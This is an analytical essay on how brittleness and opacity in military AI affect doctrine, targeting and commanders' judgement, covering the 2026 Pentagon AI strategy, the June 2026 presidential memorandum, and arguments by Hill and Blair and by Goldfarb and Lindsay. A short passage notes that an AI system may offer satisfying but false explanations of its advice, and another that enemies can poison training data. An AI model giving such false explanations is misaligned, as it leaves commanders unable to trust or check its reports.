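# How AI Brittleness and Opacity Affect the Pace of Military Strategy and Human Judgement

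## What brittleness and opacity mean in a military command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery for targets, sort intelligence reports and draft plans. Most of these programs only provide information or recommendations, and a commander still makes the formal decision. AI systems can be brittle, meaning that they work well in familiar conditions but fail sharply when conditions change. They are also often opaque, meaning that their users cannot find out why they produced a given output. Officers, engineers and scholars disagree about whether brittleness and opacity hold back military strategy and doctrine, and about how they affect commanders' judgement.

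### Learning from examples

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, by the Italian army officer Gallitelli (2025), explains that a machine-learning system instead uses data to build its own mapping from inputs to outputs. A vehicle detector, for example, maps images to labels such as "tank", "lorry" or "nothing". To build one, engineers collect thousands of images that analysts have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its labels match the analysts', without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. The designers hope that the mapping will also fit images outside the collection.

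A model that matches its examples may still miss the rule behind them. Gallitelli gives the example of a product that costs $1.00 for 100 grams, $1.50 for 150 and $2.00 for 200. The sensible rule is weight divided by 100, but infinitely many other curves pass through those three points. Adding 0.00001 × (w − 100)(w − 150)(w − 200) to the rule, where w is the weight in grams, still gives all three prices because the extra term is zero at each of those weights. At 120 grams, however, the new formula gives $1.68 instead of $1.20. Engineers call a model overfitted when it matches its examples but misses the regularity behind them, a problem that can't be detected from its score on those examples.

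Gallitelli traces brittleness to overfitting, but that is only one cause. A model can learn a real pattern and still fail because the pattern held only where its training examples came from. In July, for example, military vehicles are mostly dark shapes on lighter green ground. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it. This is called distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use have moved away from the conditions of training. The shift can be slow, as when landscapes change in satellite images, dirt builds up on a sensor, or a software update slightly alters the pictures. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* lists both the recency and the quality of data as things that training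 depends on.

According to the National Academies, current models cannot robustly flag images unlike anything in their training set. A detector labels an unfamiliar image just as it would a familiar one. Brittleness would matter less if the software raised an alarm in these cases.

Brittleness is a worse problem in war than in, say, driverless cars, because an enemy wants the system to face conditions it wasn't trained on. The enemy can mislead a detector with camouflage, concealment or decoys, without access to the computer. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who blames brittleness on training sets with too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. A car company can fill such gaps by sending out more cars, but a military may have a great deal of overhead imagery and almost none from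 the ground, because nobody had a use for ground images at the time.

### Brittleness, opacity and unpredictability

Lohn (2020) describes a brittle system as one that works well within some bounds and poorly outside them. A system can be brittle whether or not anyone understands it, so brittleness is distinct from opacity, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) defines a system as opaque when it is unclear how or why it reached a decision, and gives two possible causes. The program may have so many interlocking parts that no human could feasibly trace them, though it would be possible in principle. Or it may be a deep neural network, a layered web of adjustable numbers, whose workings do not correspond to reasons a person could follow even with unlimited patience. Either kind of system is called a "black box" because people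 can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens between. In war, opacity is a legal matter as well as a practical one, because an attacker has to discriminate between military targets and civilians. The first question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating at all if its outcome cannot be explained.

A system is unpredictable when its users cannot tell in advance which inputs will make it fail, or whether it will answer the same way twice. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. It gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its operators cannot say what it will do inside, because they do not know what is in there.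 Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. On this view, the operators need to know what the drone will do *if* it meets a given thing, which seems the right test.

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. An army trains a detector to find armoured vehicles in drone images, using pictures from a single summer, and then fights in snow against an enemy that has painted its vehicles white.

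A vehicle detector can be brittle without being opaque. Suppose training only sets the numbers in a one-line rule that flags any shape between six and eight metres long that is darker than the ground around it. The detector is brittle because it misses white vehicles in snow, but anyone who can read the rule could predict that failure before winter and explain it.

A deep neural network trained on images from every season could replace the rule. It would find white vehicles on snow as readily as green ones on grass, and long trials would teach the crews where it makes errors. The network would be opaque, because nobody could say how it finds the vehicles, but it would be neither brittle nor unpredictable. If the army trained it only on summer images, it would also be brittle, though still not necessarily unpredictable. If a trial in the first snowfall showed that it missed nearly everything,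 the unit could order crews to switch the detector off when snow lies and use binoculars instead.

A system can also be unpredictable without being brittle or opaque. For example, a vehicle detector might save battery power by checking a random half of each image. It finds the same share of vehicles in January as in July, and anyone can read the rule it follows, but it can flag a particular tank on one pass and miss it on the next.

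A commander should worry about a tank-detection network that was trained on summer pictures, was never tested in snow, and catches some white vehicles but misses others with no pattern the crew can make out. This network is brittle, untested in snow and opaque, and each fault needs a different remedy. Training it on winter pictures would make it less brittle. The crew would learn from trials when to distrust its output. An explanation of each output would help with the opacity, but would not by itself help the network detect more tanks.

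### Commander, staff and the targeting cycle

The commander of a large force works through a staff. Intelligence officers study the enemy, planners turn the commander's aims into tasks, operations officers run the current fight, and lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. For a big decision, the staff prepares several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the task, and the commander chooses one. Gallitelli puts the usual number at two or three, because a human staff has no time to prepare more.

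*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Following one enemy radar through them shows who does what.

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: the enemy's air defences must stop working in the north, these kinds of target come first, these people may approve strikes.
2. The staff develops targets. Analysts study the air-defence network as a whole and conclude that this radar matters to it. Intelligence agencies check the evidence, the staff confirms that a strike would be lawful and still useful, and the radar takes its place on a ranked list. Separate lists hold restricted targets and places that nobody may strike.
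3. Specialists compare ways of dealing with it, from bombing to jamming, and estimate the chance that each will work.
4. The commander approves the list, wholly or in part, and the staff assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess whether the strike had the intended effect, and their answer feeds back into the objectives.

The phases overlap, and their pace varies greatly. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff knows about in time to plan for, while dynamic targeting covers those identified too late for the plan, usually within the current day's operations. JP 3-60 calls for the same general rigour in both, but allows for the staff knowing less about a fleeting target before the strike. Airmen have a slogan for the sequence, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces to a 1996 speech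 by the Air Force chief of staff. AI is used mainly to find and develop targets, in platforms such as the US military's Maven Smart System. Mistakes made there can carry through to the strike. If a detector labels a school bus as a missile carrier in the second phase, the staff can carry out every later phase correctly and still hit the bus.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls targeting a command function that requires the commander's own oversight and involvement. Software that leaves the commander in that role is a decision-support system. Wood, using a definition from the Red Cross and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. Some weapons fall between the two, with a person who either controls some of the steps (a human "in the loop") or watches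 and can override the weapon ("on the loop"). A system's autonomy does not determine its opacity. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, have selected their own targets for decades, and Wood points out that most such weapons use no AI. A decision-support system may contain a network that nobody can interpret, even though the system cannot fire a weapon.

The boundary between advice and action depends on what the human does with the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even against other evidence. Writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, the strategic-studies scholar James Johnson links it to heavy mental load, time pressure and stress, all of which are common in a wartime headquarters. An officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds still formally makes the decision but exercises little judgement.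 Brittleness makes this bias more dangerous. Daily errors keep users alert, but after a system has performed superbly through six months of summer, they stop checking it just before winter, when snow may cause it to fail.

Some outputs are also harder to check than others. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes software that classifies things from software that proposes what to do. If a detector reports a tank, someone can in principle go and check. If a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, drafts a plan or predicts what the enemy intends, nobody can check the answer beforehand, and the outcome may not show whether it was right. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Failure rates, which work well for vehicle detectors, are therefore a poor measure for drafted plans.

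### Boyd's loop

Much of the argument over AI in command uses terms from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd (1987) treated the loop as a description of command and control in general, and called orientation its most important part because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Boyd used "orientation" to mean the picture of the world that a person brings to events, formed by heritage, culture, previous experience and present circumstances.

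Boyd's favourite evidence was about people, such as Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967. Gavish had radio links to three divisions, a signals staff that monitored their traffic round the clock, and air reconnaissance, but still spent most of the time at subordinates' command posts or flying between them. By Gavish's own account, listening in person to one subordinate's radio network helped correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at that subordinate's headquarters. More reports might not have helped, because people had misinterpreted the ones they had.

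Orienting depends on judgement more than observing, deciding or acting do. Sensors can do a good deal of the observing, and subordinates or machines can do the acting. Deciding is easier once the options and the stakes are clear. Orienting means working out what kind of situation this is, such as whether the lorries on the road are a supply run, a feint or people fleeing. Images alone cannot settle that, and no labelled collection of past wars contains the answer. The nearest equivalent in a machine-learning system is the training data, which fixes in advance what an input can count as. A person may notice that their old understanding of the situation no longer fits, while a detector trained on summer images keeps applying the labels it learned from them. When an opaque system recommends a course of action, it has already done the orienting, and the commander must decide without seeing how.

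*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reports criticisms that the loop is too simple, overrates speed, has little to offer outside air combat, and could not be refuted by any evidence. Johnson defends the loop by arguing that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think under uncertainty, not as a tested theory. Gallitelli presents it as a theory that the faster mind largely wins. This common reading leaves out Boyd's warning that rapidity without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually chaos.

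### Three speeds

Doctrine is the set of officially approved principles by which an armed force plans and fights. According to the foreword to the Air Force's targeting manual, doctrine should give equal attention to the past, the present and the future, but the manual has not completely adapted to the challenges it describes. Some delay is therefore normal. Doctrinal lag is the time between using a new capability and having agreed rules, training and plans for it. Strategy sits above doctrine and connects military means with the ends they serve.

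A claim that AI is "outpacing" the military could refer to the speed of technology, of doctrine and strategy, or of decisions in battle. Companies and laboratories can now produce better systems within months. Doctrine and strategy usually take years to change, because an institution has to agree on the changes, write them down, teach them and rehearse them. Decisions in battle take anywhere from seconds, for a crew facing an incoming missile, to days, for a campaign plan.

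These speeds can change independently. A headquarters may halve the time it needs to approve a strike without changing its manual. A better model may slow the staff down, because they do not yet know its weak spots and check everything again. A service can write doctrine for a machine that does not yet work. Anyone who argues that strategy is falling behind because AI makes war faster therefore needs to explain how the tempo of battle affects the pace of institutions. Speed is also not the same as quality, which Pfaff observes is harder to measure.

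The first question in dispute is whether strategy and doctrine are held back by AI that is unreliable outside familiar conditions and cannot show its reasons, or would trail behind any new technology. The second is whether working with such AI strengthens or weakens the judgement of commanders and their staffs.

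## The case for fielding AI quickly and letting doctrine catch up

Some officers and officials are willing to field AI before doctrine catches up. They accept that AI systems are brittle and opaque, but think an armed force that waits for better systems or an agreed manual could lose a war in the meantime.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield "singularity"

"On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article by John Allen and Amir Husain, popularised the word "hyperwar" for this kind of future. Allen is a retired US Marine general who commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan, and Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition. In a later book, they define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is almost absent from Boyd's loop, so that the loop takes almost no time. Commanders state the broad aim, and machines then plan, act and adapt, making thousands of smaller decisions with no further input.

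Husain and Allen reason that people can make only so many decisions before they need rest, and fall back on instinct when tired. Software does not tire and is cheap to copy, so they expect an "infinite" supply of decision-making. This would help a military concentrate its forces. A small force can beat a larger one if it gathers where the enemy cannot reinforce in time, strikes, and disperses. To do that, it must know where the enemy is weak, how soon help could arrive and which units can get there first. Machines could work this out for many units at once.

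Neither man wanted to remove human control regardless of the risks. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain warned that too little human control, too soon, would compromise transparency and safety, while too much would leave an army vulnerable to a faster enemy. In a talk called *AI Will Change War* (2021), the two urged the US to adopt safer and more explainable systems. Both had a commercial stake in the subject, since Husain ran SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board.

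Some Chinese military writers had a similar idea. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources, Kania (2017) reports that they expected a "singularity" in war, a point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. Much of the excitement came from the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, which led influential Chinese strategists to conclude that AI could do the kind of analysis that war requires. Liu Guozhi, the general in charge of the Chinese military's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

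### Why delay counts as a risk

The argument begins with the advantage of deciding faster. If a headquarters needs six hours to approve a strike on a missile launcher that moves every four, its missiles will arrive after the launcher has moved. If software cuts the approval time to one hour, the same crews and missiles can hit the launcher. Allen and Husain argue in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* that the gains from faster decisions are too large to ignore.

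They add that rivals "will not sit on the sidelines for long". An army does not set the pace of a war alone, and a lead in software may be short. At a May 2026 hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). A service that takes several years to agree on a manual could lose that lead before publishing the manual.

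The evidence that China is rushing to hand decisions to machines is mixed. Kania found no consensus on this in the Chinese military, whose commanders are reluctant to delegate even to their own subordinates. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that most Chinese writers expect humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) reports that many Chinese experts worry about "untrustworthy" AI. Kania also describes Chinese strategists studying American programmes closely because they fear falling a generation behind, so each side's haste is partly a response to the other's. Still, most of the argument for fielding AI quickly requires only that a rival might not wait, and a planner in Washington cannot rule that out, because an army can install new software without anyone outside noticing.

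Supporters of speed also hold that real use is the best test, and brittleness strengthens their case. Testers on a range can try a system only in the conditions they thought of, while soldiers in the field will run into others within weeks. Chris Manning, an Army research official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that one new Army programme works on the principles that "speed is more important than perfection" and that soldiers should try early versions. A Navy official described a new office whose purpose is to "fail fast".

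Fielding AI before doctrine is ready works where mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them. A staff officer who gets a bad summary of a report can compare it with the original, but a crew that strikes the wrong building may never find out. By May 2026, 1.4 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used the AI tools on its internal portal, GenAI.mil, but office use is little evidence of how the same models would perform against an enemy who is feeding them false information.

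If all this is right, delay is more dangerous than it looks. An official who holds a system back for another year of trials spares the people its errors would have harmed, but leaves soldiers to fight without it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American troops would suffer in combat if the country lost its technological lead. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten is better than a tired analyst who misses two, and no inquiry will count the deaths caused by leaving it in the laboratory. This seems the best argument for fielding AI quickly, but it depends on knowing both error rates in the conditions in which the army will fight.

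### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025), signed a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), also known as the AI Acceleration Strategy. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "alignment", which researchers use for the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. It also does not estimate either risk, or say what level of error would make imperfect alignment the greater one.

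Hegseth wants the military to have the latest frontier models, the most capable that AI companies sell, within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to treat a seller's ability to meet this target as a primary criterion when it buys models. The reasoning is that models improve quickly and troops should not have to work with old ones. Jessica Tillipman, a law professor, told WashingtonExec (2026) that this was an "extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building procedures for testing. The pace has also proved hard to keep up. Hegseth promised the Grok model for January (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*), but it reached GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

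To clear the way, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memorandum's list of "blockers" includes:

- limits on sharing data
- the security authorisations that software needs before it can run on a military network
- testing, evaluation and certification
- contracting rules
- hiring rules

In principle, then, the Board could excuse a target detector from a winter trial that only Pentagon policy required, but it could not waive a duty that Congress wrote into law. There are several such duties. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standards for its use of AI and to form a steering committee that will set policy on evaluation.

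In the law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), Tillipman objects that the Board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception, just as the Pentagon is losing the contracting staff who would have to exercise that discretion. She adds that the memorandum names no substitute safeguards for the rules that the Board waives. Other critics concede part of Hegseth's case. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) think that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and that testing a system once and then using it forever makes no sense for models that change constantly.

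The strategy's showpieces are seven "pace-setting projects". Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents support decisions from campaign planning to individual strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-assisted simulation |
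| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in "hours not years" |
| Project Grant | "Dynamic pressure" replaces static forms of deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all 3 million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building AI agents for office work |

Each project has one accountable leader, reports progress monthly and had to give a first demonstration within six months. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon missed that deadline. Of the projects, Agent Network bears most directly on commanders' judgement because it covers both the plan and the strike.

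Hegseth has a plan for doctrine, though the word does not appear in his memorandum. Every service chief and every head of a combatant command must appoint someone to oversee the "co-evolution" of AI systems and the concepts for fighting with them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Units would use the systems first, and the services would write the rules from what the units learned. This is a reasonable way to write doctrine for something new, provided that the lessons include the failures. Hegseth measures progress by deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and a brittle system could score well on the first three until it failed.

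### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four "pillars" are adopting AI faster, adapting commercial products, assurance, and the accountability of commanders and agency heads. Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Under the assurance pillar, they must also ensure that every system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

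The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended use. Robustness is therefore the opposite of brittleness. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system.

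The list does not include explanation, so an opaque system could meet all four definitions if it were robust and people could shape, watch and correct it. The government's standard therefore directly addresses brittleness but largely omits opacity.

Readers disagree about how much the assurance language is worth. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Kane and Chaudhry say that it requires new models to be deployed within a month and makes no office responsible for assurance, but the public text supports neither claim. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, and Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

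Vinh Nguyen, a former official of the National Security Agency, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in the same article, sees more continuity than change from President Biden's policy, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen's reading describes the memorandum better, but the memorandum has no rule for when speed and safeguards conflict. If a new model is available in 30 days and a proper test of it takes 90, an official can cite the memorandum to justify either fielding the model immediately or waiting for the test.

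### Acting on advice that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair (2025) make a separate argument in *Alien Oracles* that opacity should not stop commanders from using AI, even for their largest decisions. Their example comes from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant, whose campaign against the city of Vicksburg had stalled, decided to march deep into enemy territory, cut loose from his supply lines and attack from the rear. This broke the military rules of the day. William Sherman, Grant's subordinate and a fine general, thought Grant was entering a trap that an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring him into. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

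Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, who serves in Army Cyber Command, expect commanders to be in Sherman's position, with an AI system in Grant's. They think advanced systems will find strategies that people miss, because the systems can search far more possibilities and learn by playing against themselves. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. They also argue that the more original a recommendation is, the harder it will be to understand. A system can always produce an explanation, but the explanation may be satisfying and false, like telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.

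The commander must then either follow advice that makes no sense or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who follows similar advice. Hill and Blair do not think that training officers to be more sceptical solves this problem, because questioning every recommendation takes time. They argue that trust should come from results, as Sherman's trust in Grant did.

They still set conditions for trusting AI, which they take from the artillery, where a battery fires only when independently calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. They propose that several AI systems, developed independently and perhaps with different training data, work on the same problem. If the systems agree, their answer goes to the commander with some reason to trust it. If they disagree, people step in to find out why, much as gunners use the distance between a first shot and its target to correct their aim.

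### How far a good record reaches

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They prescribed it because it had helped similar patients. The argument for trusting an opaque AI system also rests on past results, and both arguments fail when the new case is unlike the old ones.

A system that does well in exercises can do much worse in war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planning system gives good advice in 95% of familiar situations and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 98% of situations in exercises are familiar, its success rate there is about 94% (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30). Then a war begins, the enemy does something new, and half of the situations are unfamiliar. The success rate falls to about 63%, though the software has not changed. The commander cannot see how the system reaches its answers and so has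 no easy way to tell whether a given situation is familiar to it. In the terms of the presidential memorandum, the exercises showed that the system was reliable but not that it was robust.

A record also has to be long. Even if conditions never change, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A missile-defence system can collect that many trials in testing, but no army fights 300 campaigns, so a campaign planner's record would have to come mostly from simulations and would be only as reliable as those simulations. AlphaGo made its strange move in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, which it could practise without limit under exactly the conditions of the match.

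Vicksburg is also a weaker precedent than it looks. It is famous because Grant won. If his army had starved, Sherman's objection would be the textbook example, and nobody knows how many other baffling plans failed. Sherman also had more to go on than results because, as Hill and Blair note, he knew Grant. Someone who knows how a colleague thinks has some basis for trusting that colleague in a situation new to both.

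The cross-check between systems helps only if they make different mistakes. If three systems each go wrong one time in ten, independently, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If they share a gap, say because they all learned from the same published histories and wargames, they could be wrong together one time in ten, and their agreement would add no assurance. The most important condition is therefore that the systems are developed independently, which will be hard to achieve while companies train their models on much the same text.

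The cross-check is good at catching errors, but it would also tend to flag brilliant plans, a further difficulty that Hill and Blair do not resolve. A plan as odd as Grant's would probably come from one system while the others proposed something conventional, so the cross-check would pass it to a human. That person would then have to judge the kind of plan that, on Hill and Blair's account, humans cannot understand.

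Units may still be able to trust an opaque system for frequent tasks with checkable results, such as spotting aircraft on known airfields. But even for these tasks, replacing models quickly weakens the case for trusting them on their track record. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, the record a unit has built up will be for a model it no longer uses. Engineers can build a record for the new model by running it on the old cases overnight, but that record will cover only conditions that have already occurred.

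## The case that AI makes human judgement more valuable

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that the more an armed force relies on AI, the more it will depend on people. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay is a scholar of international relations and former US Navy intelligence officer. They divide a commander's decision into parts and argue that today's AI mainly does one of them, prediction. People who want to field AI quickly mostly treat the decision as a single thing that software can speed up.

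### Prediction and judgement

In their scheme, a decision requires data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. It includes forecasting, labelling a shape in a photograph and translating an intercepted message. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example of an AI system that predicts rain from past weather. A person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

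The same division applies to a building that may be an enemy command post. Let p be the probability that it is one, V the value of destroying a command post, and H the harm of destroying a home by mistake. Leaving the law aside, a strike is worth making if pV exceeds (1 − p)H, which means p must be greater than H/(V + H). Software can estimate p, but V and H depend on what the army and its government care about. A commander who thinks V and H are equal will strike when p is above 50%, while one who thinks H is nine times V will strike only above 90%. If the software estimates p at 80%, the first commander will strike and the second will not.

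Two goods are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with bread and butter. Suppose a staff can assess ten buildings a day, and two of them score between 50% and 90%. The commander's view of V and H decides what happens to those two. If software assesses 1,000 buildings a day with the same spread of scores, the commander's view decides what happens to 200. Good data also become more valuable, because a fault in one source can spoil every prediction that relies on it.

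A commander could fix the threshold at 90% in advance and let the software apply it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) accept that people can automate a decision when they can specify their judgement beforehand, and expect this to concentrate power at the top. But H differs between a shed and a block of flats, and it may change overnight if ceasefire talks begin. Where cases differ this much, somebody has to judge each one, and decisions move down to the people who know the details. Medicine has the same split. Some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, while diabetes or depression needs different treatment in different patients.

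Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who worked out the economic theory behind this argument in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), found that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. A forecast is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to do about it. War involves some of the hardest judgements there are, so readily available forecasts may sometimes just give a commander more choices than anyone can think through.

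Another problem is that Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgement more narrowly than officers usually do. Officers who praise a general's judgement usually mean both reading the situation and knowing what to want from it. Goldfarb and Lindsay count only the second as judgement, although they also rely on people to notice when the data no longer fit. They match prediction to the orienting step of Boyd's loop and judgement to the deciding step. If orienting counts as prediction, AI is already moving into the part of command that Boyd valued most.

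### Four kinds of military task

Whether an army should automate a task depends on how much good data it has and how hard the judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine these two factors in a table.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

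Ordering brake pads for lorries is an easy task for AI. An army has years of records on how fast the pads wear out, everyone agrees that lorries need working brakes, and mistakes soon show up in the depot.

Tasks with clear aims but poor data are more dangerous, because they look ready for automation. Everyone agrees that an air-defence crew should shoot down enemy drones and spare its own aircraft, but software built for that aim may still hit the wrong target if the enemy uses a type of drone it was not trained on. The vehicle detector trained on summer pictures is another example of a clear aim with poor data.

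Intelligence staffs have more intercepts and images than they can read, and what they should look for depends on the commander's plans, which change. AI can help sort this material if analysts put a lot of work into guiding and checking it. Deciding whether to open a second front is harder still, because there are few comparable cases and ministers may disagree about what the war is for.

This is more useful than arguing about whether AI "works" in war. However, the bottom right corner of the table overrates people. Sparse data also make human predictions worse, and officials are not good at allowing for that. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". The finding concerns estimates of what is true or likely, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call prediction, so it does not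 affect their claim about values. But it is a reason to doubt that officers will reliably notice when a machine's prediction is wrong.

### More complex armies, and new things to attack

If AI needs good data and clear judgement, an army that adopts it needs people to clean the data, negotiate access to an ally's data, repair the software and decide what it should predict. Goldfarb and Lindsay point to guided weapons as a precedent. These weapons let air forces hit a target with far fewer bombs, but choosing the right target took more complex command systems and more skilled staff.

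Much of the new work would fall on junior people. The US Marine general Charles Krulak wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions can have large political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this corporal will also have to check the data behind a prediction, decide whether acting on it serves the mission, and sometimes reprogram the system. They also expect responsibility to become less clear as more people contribute to each decision. More people can then block a decision, and after a disaster each can blame someone else.

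The second consequence is that data and judgement become targets, because an enemy has good reason to attack whatever an army depends on. The enemy can feed false examples into the data, or spread disinformation to split an alliance over its aims. It can also change the problem that the AI was built to solve. Suppose a network has become very good at finding missile launchers in forests, and the enemy moves them into school playgrounds. The network's predictions get worse because the new images are unlike its training data, and the commander's judgement also suffers, since deciding whether to fire is now much harder.

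### Why the wars may be long

The hyperwar writers expect faster decisions to produce faster wars. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI may make wars slower, because the weaker side will not keep fighting in ways that favour AI. As it adapts, it has reason to push the war towards situations where data are poor and aims are disputed, where AI helps least. The side with AI may win its battles quickly but still argue for a long time, at home and with its allies, about what it is doing.

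Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds another reason, which is that war is partly a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. An army of robots shows that its owner can kill, but not whether its owner would accept losses. The other side may try to find out by attacking civilians, fighting where there are no robots, or prolonging the war.

Most of Lindsay's article is about institutions, the shared rules and routines that make behaviour predictable. A ride-sharing company can automate its routes and billing because it has standard maps, trip records and a fairly stable market. War breaks out where shared rules are weak. It is also evidence that at least one side predicted badly, since two sides that both knew how the fighting would end would usually prefer a deal.

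Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. They include large sets of examples, clear feedback and no need for a detailed explanation. War makes all eight hard to meet, though Lindsay allows that commanders tolerate a good deal of error. Another condition is that what a system learns about should not change quickly, so if AI does speed up war, it will undermine its own success. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that most resemble peace, such as personnel and supply.

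The war in Ukraine provides only a limited test of these expectations. Early in the war, Goldfarb and Lindsay observed that AI was prolonging it by helping Ukraine to resist, through intelligence analysis and cyber defence. The war has been long, but many wars are, and one case cannot separate the effect of AI from that of Western weapons or Russian planning.

Iran looks like a harder case for this argument, because American forces struck 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay attributes that speed to decades of practice in gathering intelligence and planning strikes, and to the many people who keep the software running. Lindsay also attributes failures to human decisions, arguing that lax Israeli rules of engagement (a value of H set too low, in the earlier formula) probably did more than automation bias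 to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza.

An argument like this risks becoming impossible to refute if people get the credit for a fast campaign and the blame for a mistaken strike, because both outcomes would then count as evidence that human judgement matters. A better test would be whether a force could sharply cut its targeting staff and still choose targets as well.

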